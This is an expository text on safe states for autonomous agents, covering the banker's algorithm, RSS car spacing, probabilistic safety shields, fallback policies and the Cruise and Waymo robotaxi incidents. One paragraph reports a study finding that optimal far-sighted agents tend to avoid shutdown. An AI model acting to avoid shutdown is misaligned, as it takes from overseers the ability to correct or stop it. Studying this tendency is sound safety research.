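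If a designer lets the agent's strategy depend on the future, they may count states as safe that no real agent could survive. Suppose the robot must enter one of two corridors now, and a minute later a person will lock the far end of one of them. The robot could always choose correctly if it knew the person's plans, but seeing everything the person has done so far does not help. *Dominance Regions of Pursuit-evasion Games in Non-anticipative Information Patterns* (2025) corrects an earlier analysis of pursuit, in which the pursuer could apparently base its moves on what the evader would do later. It limits the pursuer to non-anticipative strategies, which use only the past and the present.

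To compute the set in a finite world, the designer trims as before, but keeps an action only if every outcome the others could cause lies in the remaining set. The shield for the water tank did this for every permitted rate of inflow. Grid methods have the same limit on dimensions here as for the viability kernel. For linear systems, Kaynama and colleagues instead approximate the set from inside with ellipsoids, and the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of dimensions. They applied this method to a 12-dimensional model of a four-rotor aircraft in unknown wind. Any controller could fly the aircraft inside the ellipsoids, and a safety controller took over at the boundary.

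A policy that works against the worst possible wind also works against any milder one, so the designer doesn't need a forecast. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* specifies that this protection extends only to disturbances within the assumed family. The designer therefore still needs to know the range of actions open to other actors, though not which ones they will take.

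### The banker's algorithm

The term "safe state" has had a worst-case meaning in operating system design since the 1960s. Several programs share a limited resource, such as pages of memory, and may request more of it as they run. If each program holds some pages and waits for pages that another one holds, none can continue. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called this deadlock a "deadly embrace" and proposed that the operating system act like a careful banker. Each program must declare in advance the most it will ever need and, provided it eventually gets what it needs, must finish in a finite time and give everything back.

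Dijkstra (1982), in *The mathematics behind the Banker's Algorithm*, calls a pattern of loans and needs safe if the banker has a strategy that guarantees every request will be granted within a finite time. The banker is the agent and the programs are the other actors. The banker cannot know when a program will ask for more, but knows the program's limit and sees each request before answering it.

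Suppose there are 10 units and three programs, X, Y and Z.

| Program | Declared maximum | Holds | May still request | Holds if Z gets one more | May still request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 9 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Free units | | 2 | | 1 | |

The state is safe at first. The banker has 2 free units and can give Y the 1 it may still request. Y then finishes and returns its units, which leaves 4 free. That is enough for X to finish, which leaves 8 free, enough for Z.

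Now suppose Z asks for one more unit. If the banker agrees, 1 unit remains free. Y can still finish, leaving 3 units free, but X may request 4 and Z may request 6. If both ask for everything before returning anything, neither can finish. The new state is therefore unsafe, and the banker makes Z wait.

However, nothing would be deadlocked at that moment. Y could continue, and X might finish without asking for its last 4 units. The NYU lecture notes *Operating Systems* (2008) note that in many unsafe states every program will finish if the manager is lucky. Failure outside the discriminating kernel may depend on what the other actors do, unlike the fall of a robot that is Slipping.

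Dijkstra proved that the banker needs to try only one order, even though ten programs can finish in more than three million orders. At each step the banker picks any program whose remaining request the free units can cover, and counts its loan as returned. If no such program is left, each remaining program may request more than is free, even though all the others have returned everything. If the remaining programs all request their maximum, none of them can finish, and no other order would have avoided this. Dijkstra also credits L. Zwanenburg with a shortcut. When a program Z requests an extra unit in a safe state, the banker can stop checking as soon as Z can finish, because Z then returns that unit and the other programs are no worse off than if it had never made the request.

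A simpler rule would let programs run together only if their declared maximums add up to no more than 10. Deadlock would then be impossible however the banker granted requests, so every state would be in the banker's invariance kernel. But the declared maximums of any two of these three programs add up to at least 11, so the programs would have to run one at a time. The banker's algorithm can run all three at once because it relies on the banker to choose carefully which requests to grant, even if every program asks for its declared maximum.

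It assumes that the programs follow the rules. If Y declared a maximum of 3 and then needed 6, or kept its units forever, the state that looked safe could still end in deadlock.

### Cars that assume others keep within limits

An operating system can refuse a program that exceeds its declared maximum, but a car cannot stop other drivers from doing something unexpected. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. They argue that no such action exists on an ordinary road. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. A rule against ever being in that position would mean "staying in the parking lot".

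Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, instead assumes that other road users keep within stated limits. For a car that follows another in a single lane, it gives a minimum safe distance. The car behind has speed v_r and the car in front has speed v_f. The model assumes that the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate by up to a, and after that it brakes by at least b_min. The safe distance is

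d = v_r ρ + a ρ²/2 + (v_r + a ρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the farthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 1 second, a is 2, b_min is 5 and b_max is 8 metres per second squared. The rear car needs up to 20 + 1 + 48.4 = 69.4 metres to stop and the front car needs at least 25, so the safe distance is 44.4 metres.

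When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must respond in the prescribed way until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that the rear car then never hits the front car, if the front car keeps to the braking limit and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a computer-checked proof that cars following the model in the direction of travel do not collide. The proof places no other restriction on how the rear car drives. Under the assumed limits, a safe distance is therefore safe for every policy that includes the prescribed response.

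This is valuable for software that changes often, because the proof still holds for a new version as long as that version makes the prescribed response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that showing a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours by test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and that changing a single line of the planning code would mean starting again. Simulation has a similar weakness, because a simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one policy may not reproduce how human drivers react to another.

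The guarantee no longer holds if another driver exceeds a limit. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres. A rear car that started 44.4 metres behind and responded as slowly as the rules allow would need 5 metres more than it had, and would hit the front car at about 7 metres per second. The proof therefore no longer rules out an accident, although a rear car that braked at 8 would still stop in time.

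The designer could assume harder braking by the front car. A limit of 10 m/s² increases the safe distance to 49.4 metres. With no limit, the distance is 69.4 metres, because the rear car has to treat every car ahead as already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that having no limit would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the limits. A regulator who sets them also decides which behaviour by other drivers a car can be unprepared for and still count as safe.

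For accidents outside the limits, the model offers a guarantee about blame. If one car responded properly and another did not, the second is responsible for the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also show that there would be no accidents if all road users kept to the assumptions and responded properly. Assigning responsibility may settle a lawsuit and gives manufacturers a clear standard to meet, but it does not make the passengers safer. The model also requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another, whoever is at fault. The car boxed in on the motorway cannot do this, so its safety depends on what the drivers around it do.

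## Expected harm and accepted risk

A worst-case test rejects almost every state in which an agent can do useful work, while a best-case test accepts any state from which a perfectly careful agent could avoid failure. A designer who doesn't know the agent's policy might use a measure in between, such as the average chance of failure over all the policies the agent could have, but would then have to choose how much weight to give each policy.

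### Averages over policies and goals

Suppose the designer of the five-state robot draws one of its four memoryless policies at random and keeps it. Two of the four make the robot fall from the Edge, so its average chance of falling from there is 1/2. Only (work, lean) makes it fall from the Floor, so its average chance from there is 1/4.

Now suppose the robot instead chooses at random at every step, like the robot in the safety-critic example with a leaning probability q of 1/2. Its chance of ever falling is 2q/(1 + q) = 2/3 from the Edge and half that, 1/3, from the Floor. These chances are higher because a robot that retreats once may still lean on its next visit, whereas a robot with a fixed policy of retreating always retreats.

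| How the designer draws the policy | Chance of falling from the Floor | Chance of falling from the Edge |
|---|---|---|
| One memoryless policy, drawn once and kept | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A new random choice at every step | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The same, with "lean left" and "lean right" as separate actions | 2/5 | 4/5 |

The last row describes the same robot in the same room, but the designer has listed leaning as two actions. None of the rows predicts what a trained robot will do. A robot rewarded for leaning will probably learn to lean.

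Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, average over goals instead. They assume that the agent acts optimally for whatever reward function R it has, and define the POWER of a state as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [ V_R(s) − R(s) ]

Here V_R(s) is the largest expected discounted reward the agent can earn from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over already being in s, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

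POWER measures how well an agent could pursue a wide range of goals, which is different from safety. Suppose each of the robot's states has an independent random reward, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Off, Slipping and Fallen then all have a POWER of 1/2, because from each one the robot will spend its whole future in a single state. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of Floor and Edge approaches 35/48, or about 0.73, because the robot can choose between ending up in Off, going back and forth, and ending up in Fallen. Being able to fall therefore raises POWER. The designer could give Fallen a low reward in every draw, but that would put the failure set into the weights by hand.

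Turner and colleagues accept that POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal rewards only a certain dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER. They therefore compare states across many distributions. They start from any distribution and form every version of it that changes which states get which rewards. If one state offers a copy of every option a second state offers, at least as many versions give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. With similar arguments, they prove that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal for a far-sighted agent to avoid shutdown. However, "most" counts each version once, and Turner and colleagues concede that some versions may be more likely than others in practice, since designers try to write good reward functions.

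### Three chances of failure

A designer who accepts some risk can keep the best case, the worst case and the current policy as separate measures, and replace certainty with probability. Let P_π(s) be the probability that an agent in state s ever reaches the failure set under policy π. The best-case and worst-case probabilities, which Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, use to build filters, are

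P_min(s) = the smallest value of P_π(s) over all policies

P_max(s) = the largest value of P_π(s) over all policies

For every policy π, P_π(s) lies between P_min(s) and P_max(s). In a finite world, the viability kernel is the set of states where P_min is zero, the policy-relative safe set is where P_π is zero, and the invariance kernel is where P_max is zero.

All three sets can grow when the risk threshold is above zero. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares the states that are safe enough under a given policy with those that are safe enough under the best policy for each state. The first set always lies inside the second, and the two are equal if the given policy minimises the chance of failure from every state.

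Suppose the Edge becomes slippery, so that retreating works 90 percent of the time and otherwise sends the robot to Slipping. P_min is now 0 in Off and on the Floor, 0.1 at the Edge and 1 in Slipping. With a risk threshold of 0.2, the Edge is still acceptable. But the policy (work, retreat), which used to be safe from every state in the viability kernel, now makes the robot certain to fall eventually, because the robot keeps returning to the Edge until it slips.

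A robot that makes n trips from the Floor to the Edge and then docks falls with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 10 percent for one trip, 19 percent for two and 27.1 percent for three, so a threshold of 0.2 allows two trips. The robot visits the same states and takes the same actions on each trip, so whether it may make another depends on how many it has already made.

A filter that ignores the past and checks only the risk of working once more and then docking will allow every trip, because each time the robot is back on the Floor, that risk is only 10 percent, which is below the threshold. The robot will eventually fall. Heck and colleagues make the same criticism of a common type of filter called a δ-shield, which blocks an action only if it raises the best-case chance of failure by more than a set factor or amount.

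### Limits on expected cost

Much of the research on safe learning limits the average amount of harm instead of the chance of failure. In a constrained Markov decision process, each action has a cost c as well as a reward r, and the agent solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ κᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where κ is the discount factor for costs and d is the limit. This is more general than a risk threshold. If the cost is 1 when the agent first fails and 0 otherwise, and κ is 1, the expected cost is the probability of failure.

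With other costs, policies whose risks differ in ways that matter can have the same expected cost, such as one that causes damage of 1 in every run and one that causes damage of 100 in 1 percent of runs. Discounting also gives little weight to distant failures, as it does with learned safety values. Goodall and Belardinelli consider limits on expected cost inappropriate for many highly safety-critical uses, because they hold only on average and often come without rigorous guarantees. Their own method assigns every failure the same cost, regardless of when it happens.

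*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example in which expected cost is limited to 0.5. The best permitted policy takes a risky action half the time, for an expected cost and an expected reward of 0.5 each. A zero-risk filter would never allow the risky action. A rule that kept the cost of every run below 0.5 would also exclude this policy, since some of its runs exceed 0.5 and it meets the limit only because its other runs bring the average down.

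### The chance of getting home

A designer who cannot list every failure might ask instead that the agent always be able to undo what it has done. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety in this way for agents that explore an unfamiliar environment. An agent follows its policy π from a home state until someone recalls it at a random time T, and then switches to a return policy ρ. The policy π is δ-safe if

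for some ρ, E[ probability of reaching home from s_T under ρ ] ≥ δ

The average covers both chance and the designer's uncertainty about how the world works. For a robot helicopter that is learning to fly, δ is the chance that it can land safely whenever its operator ends the experiment. The definition uses the agent's actual policy until it is recalled and the best available policy afterwards.

For the five-state robot, the result depends on which state is home. If home is the Floor, docking is as bad as falling, because the robot cannot leave Off or Fallen. If home is Off, the robot can return home from Off, the Floor and the Edge, the three states in its viability kernel.

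Moldovan and Abbeel argue that safety is a property of policies, not of states or actions. In their example, one policy passes through a certain state repeatedly and is safe at a level of 0.8. Another policy starts with the same action and reaches the same state, but then repeats a different action until it is certain to end in a trap.

They also reject two easier definitions. One would require only that a way home exists in each world the designer considers possible. But if the way home is the upper path in one world and the lower path in another, an agent that doesn't know which world it is in may choose the wrong path. The other would average the possible worlds into a single model. Suppose a lift either always works or never works, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each press of the button works half the time, so an agent that keeps pressing is certain to get home, when its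 actual chance is one half.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check by solving two ordinary planning problems, one for returning and one for exploring. Their method handled grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 squares and explored better than standard methods, which assume the agent can recover from every mistake.

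Being able to return does not make an agent safe if it can do harm on the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes tests of an exploration method with a simulated rover near a crater. A version of the method that avoided dangerous ground but did not check for a way back soon led the rover to a place with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked only for a way back classified the whole area as safe. The full method, which required both safe ground and a way back, explored more than 80 percent of the area the rover could reach safely.

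### Why no filter is both safe and fully permissive

At a risk threshold of zero, a filter that allows exactly the viable actions prevents every failure and never changes a policy that was already safe. For higher thresholds, Heck and colleagues call a filter safe if every filtered policy stays within the threshold, and permissive if it never changes a policy that already meets the threshold. They prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state world in which no filter is both safe and permissive.

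Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a robot is in a room with two drops. A gust of wind pushes the robot to the left or right edge with equal probability. At either edge, the robot can retreat to safety or lean and fall.

| At the left-hand edge | At the right-hand edge | Chance of falling | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| retreat | retreat | 0 | yes |
| lean | retreat | 0.5 | yes |
| retreat | lean | 0.5 | yes |
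| lean | lean | 1 | no |

A permissive filter has to let the robot lean at the left-hand edge, because the policy (lean, retreat) is within the threshold, and at the right-hand edge, because (retreat, lean) is too. The policy (lean, lean) therefore passes through the filter unchanged. Under that policy the robot always falls, so the filter is not safe.

More memory would not help, because when the robot is at the left-hand edge and about to lean, its history is the same whether it would have retreated or leaned at the right-hand edge. Whether leaning is acceptable depends on what the policy would have done in the branch the robot did not enter. A filter that could read the whole program could calculate this, but it would be checking one particular policy and would have to repeat the check after every update.

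The same argument works for other thresholds if the designer adds an earlier step. For a threshold of 0.1, this step could make the robot fall immediately with probability 0.05, send it to the fork with probability 0.1, and otherwise leave it permanently safe. If p is the robot's chance of falling once it reaches the fork, its total risk is 0.05 + 0.1p. This is at most 0.1 exactly when p is at most 0.5, so the filter has the same problem as before.

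The example also shows how permissive a risk threshold can be. A robot that leans at the left-hand edge is certain to fall. Its policy is acceptable only because the risk is calculated before the wind blows, when the calculation still includes the half of the cases in which the robot would have been careful.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated filters

No filter can always have both properties, so Heck and colleagues build filters that keep one in full and the other in part. Their optimistic shield treats the policy as if it would take the safest actions in every branch it has not entered, and their pessimistic shield treats it as if it would take the most dangerous ones.

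One example has three stages. In each of the first two, the agent can take a safe action or a risky one that fails 10 percent of the time. In the last, a 10 percent chance of failure is unavoidable. The total risk of failure is therefore 0.1 in the best case and 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 in the worst case. The risk threshold is 0.2. The proposed policy would choose each action with probability 0.5 in the first stage.

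The optimistic shield has a budget of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 for risk beyond the unavoidable minimum. The coin toss raises the best-case risk from 0.1 to 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.045. This is within the budget, so the shield allows the toss.

The pessimistic shield requires the policy to reduce the worst-case risk by 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 before it may take risks. The coin toss lowers the worst-case risk to 0.2305, an incurred safety of only 0.0405, so the shield substitutes the safe action. If the policy had proposed the safe action itself, the worst-case risk would have dropped by 0.081, and the policy could have taken the risky action in the second stage.

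The optimistic shield can let through a policy that is too dangerous. Suppose the policy tosses the coin and then always takes the risky action in the second stage. Its total risk is 0.2305, above the threshold of 0.1. The shield keeps a running total for the path the agent is on, and weights each new risk by the probability of having taken that path. If the coin chose the risky action and the agent survived, the total reaches 0.0855. If the coin chose the safe action, it reaches 0.09. Both totals are below the threshold, so the shield never intervenes.

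The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the threshold, but it guarantees only that the choices on each individual path could have come from such a policy. The pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the threshold, and it interferes only while the choices so far could have come from a policy that exceeds the threshold. In the experiments, this shield was hardly more useful than a zero-risk filter.

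Between these two are the saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. In the room with two drops, one saturated shield lets the robot lean only on the left and another lets it lean only on the right. Many others allow leaning with a probability of up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the room and the robot's body don't determine which one to use, so the designer has to decide how much risk the robot may take on each side.

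One method uses a log of the agent's proposed actions to decide which to allow. It starts with a filter that allows only the safest actions, then goes through the log and adds each proposal to the allowed list if the filter would remain safe. The order of the log matters because a risky but useless action can use up the risk budget before a useful one is considered.

The designer can also extend the filter while the agent is in use, but only between runs. Suppose the filter instead updated itself at every step. If the wind blew the robot to the left-hand edge and the robot proposed to lean, the filter would add leaning on the left to its list, since that alone is within the threshold. If the wind blew the robot to the right-hand edge, the filter would add leaning on the right for the same reason. Each updated filter is safe, but the robot would fall whichever way the wind blew. If the filter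 changes only between runs, the same list applies in both cases, so it can allow leaning on only one side.

Heck and colleagues tested the filters on a slippery corridor, a device managing its battery, and two drone-delivery tasks. The table shows the results for an agent that ignored safety, with a threshold of 20 percent. Each filtered entry gives the chance of failure, then the share of the agent's choices that the filter allowed.

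| Task | No filter | Zero-risk filter | δ-shield (additive) | Filter extended between runs | Memoryless version, built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 94% | 12.5%; 74% |
| Battery | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 6.2%; 87% | 15.5%; 92% |
| Drone, small map | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 54% | 5.4%; 24% |
| Drone, large map | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% | 0%; 16% |

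The δ-shield exceeded the threshold in two of the four tasks, although on the large map it was safer and more permissive than the extended filter. Memory made a large difference in the drone tasks but not in the battery task. The filters built from logs usually needed about 40,000 recorded steps to become nearly as permissive as they would get. All the guarantees assume that the designer knows the exact outcome probabilities.

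### Carrying the risk budget in the state

The impossibility proof relies on the filter not knowing what the agent would do in the other branch. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove this obstacle by making the agent declare it. They attach to each state a number q, the largest chance of failure that the agent may still run. With every action, the agent also states the budget it will have in each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

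1. The average of the next budgets, weighted by their probabilities, is at most q.
2. The budget in each next state s′ is at least P_min(s′).

The first condition stops the agent from creating risk out of nothing, and the second ensures that it can always keep to its budget. In the room with two drops, a robot with a budget of 0.5 has to divide it between the edges before the wind blows. It cannot assign 1 to both edges, but it can assign 1 to the left edge and 0 to the right, which lets it lean only on the left.

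On the slippery Edge, the robot can use its budget instead of a count of past trips. Suppose it starts on the Floor with a budget of 0.2. The 10 percent chance of slipping uses up 0.1, so if the robot gets back, its budget is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.111. After another successful trip, about 0.012 is left, and since every visit to the Edge requires at least 0.1, the robot has to dock.

A pair of state and budget is acceptable exactly when q is at least P_min(s), whatever policy the agent will follow. A designer can therefore list the acceptable pairs in advance, but a list of states alone would not be enough. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy that obeys the two conditions stays within the original threshold. If P_min is exact, the best of these policies earns at least as much reward as any other policy that meets the threshold. This doesn't contradict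 the result of Heck and colleagues, because their filters have to work with agents that propose actions but not budgets.

In the experiments, agents trained with this method stayed within the threshold throughout training. The largest task, a version of Pacman, had more than 100,000 states even after the researchers left the coins out of the safety calculation. The agents usually learned slightly more slowly than unfiltered ones, but they were much slower in a task where the direct route led through lava and they had to find a bridge or a way round. Two standard methods based on expected cost seemed to learn the limit but failed to earn a good reward in some tasks.

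This method requires the designer to know how the agent's actions affect safety. *ProSh* replaces that knowledge with a learned estimate of the smallest expected cost from each state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a limit on the expected cost during training, which loosens as the estimate gets less accurate. Their proof that *ProSh* preserves the best achievable reward covers only deterministic environments.

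Goodall and Belardinelli instead divide the total accepted risk over time, giving each step a small threshold so that the thresholds add up to no more than the total. The filter allows an action if taking it and then switching to a backup policy would keep the chance of failure below that step's threshold. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. This works for agents that announce nothing, but it is less flexible. If a total of 10 percent is spread evenly over 100 steps, each step gets 0.1 percent. At every step, the filter then blocks any action with a 5 percent risk, even if the agent would take it only once.

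### How long the agent has to stay safe

If the total risk is fixed, a longer run allows less risk at each step. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of staying safe at each step has about a 37 percent chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and less than a 0.01 percent chance of staying safe for 10,000. To have a 99 percent chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps, it would need a chance of about 99.999 percent at each step.

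The horizon can also change which of two policies is safer. Suppose one policy takes a single 5 percent risk at the start and none later, while another takes a 0.1 percent risk at every step. The second policy is safer over 10 steps, but after about 51 steps its cumulative risk exceeds 5 percent and the first becomes safer.

If every policy keeps running at least some small fixed risk at each step, the chance of avoiding failure forever is zero from every state. A limit on the probability of ever failing then rejects all states alike. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *EigenSafe*, therefore measure how fast the chance of survival shrinks. Let Z(t, s) be the probability that an agent in state s survives t steps under its policy. Z(t + 1, s) is the average of Z(t, s′) over the possible next states s′. Repeating this averaging multiplies by the same matrix each time, and in the long run its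 largest eigenvalue λ dominates:

Z(t, s) ≈ c φ(s) λᵗ

Here c is a constant, and φ is the eigenfunction, which is zero in the failure states and satisfies

the average of φ(s′) over the next states = λ φ(s)

Suppose a robot on the Floor waits half the time and works half the time, always retreats from the slippery Edge, and never docks. Slipping counts as a failure here, since a fall is certain from there. The equations for the two remaining states are

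λ φ(Floor) = 0.5 φ(Floor) + 0.5 φ(Edge)

λ φ(Edge) = 0.9 φ(Floor)

The largest solution is λ ≈ 0.966, with φ(Edge) about 93 percent of φ(Floor). In the long run, the robot's chance of survival therefore shrinks by about 3.4 percent per step, and it is about 7 percent lower if the robot starts at the Edge rather than on the Floor. A robot that starts on the Floor has about a 3 percent chance of surviving 100 steps.

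The rate λ is the same for every starting state, so it describes the policy and not the state. The starting state affects only the factor φ(s), which also depends on the policy. Jang and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent usually moves in the intended direction but sometimes drifts off course. Its chances of survival from three squares fall at different rates at first but eventually fall at the same rate.

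The formula requires that the agent can get from any safe state to any other before it fails. A robot that can dock permanently doesn't meet this condition. If it always has some chance of docking, λ is 1, and φ, scaled to equal 1 in Off, is the probability that the robot never falls.

Jang and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate λ and φ from recorded steps, without a model of the environment. In four simulated tasks, their agents balanced reward and survival better than three comparison methods, including RESPO. They also tested a robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. The arm had learned from 150 successful and 203 failed demonstrations. At each step, its policy proposed 50 actions, and a filter ranked them by estimated safety. Picking the tenth-safest action worked best, and was safer than a policy trained only on the successful demonstrations.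 Always picking the top-ranked action did worse, probably because those actions were often unlike anything in the data, which made their safety estimates unreliable. When an agent learns its policy and these estimates at the same time, the method may overestimate the safety of some states until the policy stabilizes.

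## Safety that rests on a fallback: stopping, doing nothing, shutting down

Designers who can neither predict an agent's policy nor compute the viability kernel often rely on a fallback policy, a fixed course of action such as braking, docking or switching off. They call a state safe if the fallback, started there, avoids failure forever. If π₀ is the fallback, these states form its policy-relative safe set, Safe(π₀). Like any single policy's safe set, it is easier to check than the viability kernel. It doesn't depend on the program the agent runs, but it does depend on the fallback. Suppose an engineer is choosing an emergency stop for the five-state robot.

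| Fallback | Safe(π₀) |
|---|---|
| Retreat if at the Edge, then dock | Off, Floor, Edge |
| Lock the wheels and stay put | Off, Floor, Edge |
| Cut the power, if the robot needs its motors to keep its balance at the Edge | Off, Floor |

The definition also assumes that the fallback starts in time. Locking the wheels saves the robot at the Edge, but not one step later when it is Slipping. A safety filter therefore has to switch to the fallback before an action takes the robot out of Safe(π₀), and a person with a stop button may be too slow to do this.

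### The stopped car as a safe state

In functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with faults in control systems, a safe state is a mode with acceptable remaining risk that a machine can enter when something fails. For many machines, this means stopping. A factory press with its power cut cannot crush anyone's hand. An aircraft in flight, however, has no safe state until it lands.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a "minimal risk condition" for driverless cars as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Older wording, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, called it a "low-risk operating condition". An inspector can easily see whether a car meets the new definition, but a car can be stable and stopped in a dangerous place. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy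 of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, the condition need not carry the lowest possible risk.

He was writing about a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before stopping again. The department concluded that the second movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some.

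The car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped sooner because the software detected a wheel slipping, not because it had detected that someone was trapped.

Cruise's software had two fallbacks after a collision and chose between them by the type and apparent severity of the impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the system mistook this impact for one from the side, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The company estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to an investigation report that Cruise released (2024), this was the first collision in which one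 of its driverless cars had injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles. Even at the higher estimated rate, a fleet would have less than an even chance of such a collision in five million miles.

After the first stop, the car could have avoided causing further injury by staying put, but not by pulling over. The software had to choose which fallback to use, and it chose wrongly because its description of the state did not include the person under the car. Replacing the agent's policy with a fallback had removed one source of error but introduced another, since the fallback relied on the same sensors. Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every pedestrian is, including underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. He suggests that public anger about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged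 Cruise to make its cars move so quickly.

### When every car stops at once

Cruise's remedy was a software update that would have kept the car stationary. Two years later, robotaxis in San Francisco caused problems by stopping. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of the city and knocked out traffic lights. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, published by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and Waymo suspended its service. Fortune (2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of intersections while other traffic swerved around them.

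Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo had designed its software to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but that the software sometimes requests confirmation before driving on. The company said its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully on the day of the outage. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Koopman explains that too many cars requested help at once for the remote staff to handle.

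Stopping to ask a remote worker for help is a sensible fallback for a single car, because someone will answer soon and other drivers can go round it in the meantime. But if 1,500 cars ask at once and 30 workers need two minutes for each request, the last car waits 100 minutes. Its position, speed and intersection are the same as on an ordinary evening, so a safe set that describes only the car and its surroundings would still include it. The state therefore has to include the number of other cars waiting for help.

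Whether a stopped car is safe also depends on what counts as a failure. If only collisions count, a car that blocks a lane for an hour may be safe. But city officials had warned before the blackout that stalled robotaxis could delay police and fire crews, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of stalled cars in an earthquake, flood or fire.

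Staying put would have been right for the Cruise car but was wrong for many of the Waymo cars. A designer could give a car both responses and a rule for choosing between them, but would then have to show that the rule works, much as they would for any other driving policy.

### Shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters

A fallback divides the viability kernel into states that are safe if the system is left alone and states that are safe only if somebody keeps managing it. In 2016, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues divided the second group further, in a classification designed for problems such as climate policy, where people can influence a system but rarely control it fully. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) restated the classification in terms of viability theory so that a computer could find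 the regions it defines.

They call what the system does without intervention the default, which plays the part of π₀ here. Some states are desirable and the rest, which play the part of the failure set, are undesirable, although the system may be able to enter an undesirable state and come back. Let Capt(Z) be the set of states from which some policy reaches Z in finite time, and let Capt⁺(Z) be the set from which it can do so without passing through an undesirable state. The regions are then

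Shelters = Safe(π₀)

Manageable region = Viab

Glades = Capt⁺(Shelters) − Shelters

Lakes = (Viab ∩ Capt(Shelters)) − Shelters − Glades

Backwaters = Viab − Capt(Shelters)

Shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters make up the whole viability kernel and don't overlap. Kittel and colleagues illustrate them with ducklings on a river. The ducklings can rest in their nest, but everywhere else they have to swim against the current or drift towards predators.

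A robot on a ramp above a drop is in a similar situation if it rolls down whenever its motors stop. Its dock, on level ground, is a shelter.

| Region | The robot's way back to the dock | What happens if the motors stop now |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | it is already there | nothing |
| Glade | over dry floor | it rolls towards the drop |
| Lake | only through water that damages it | it rolls towards the drop |
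| Backwater | none | it rolls towards the drop |

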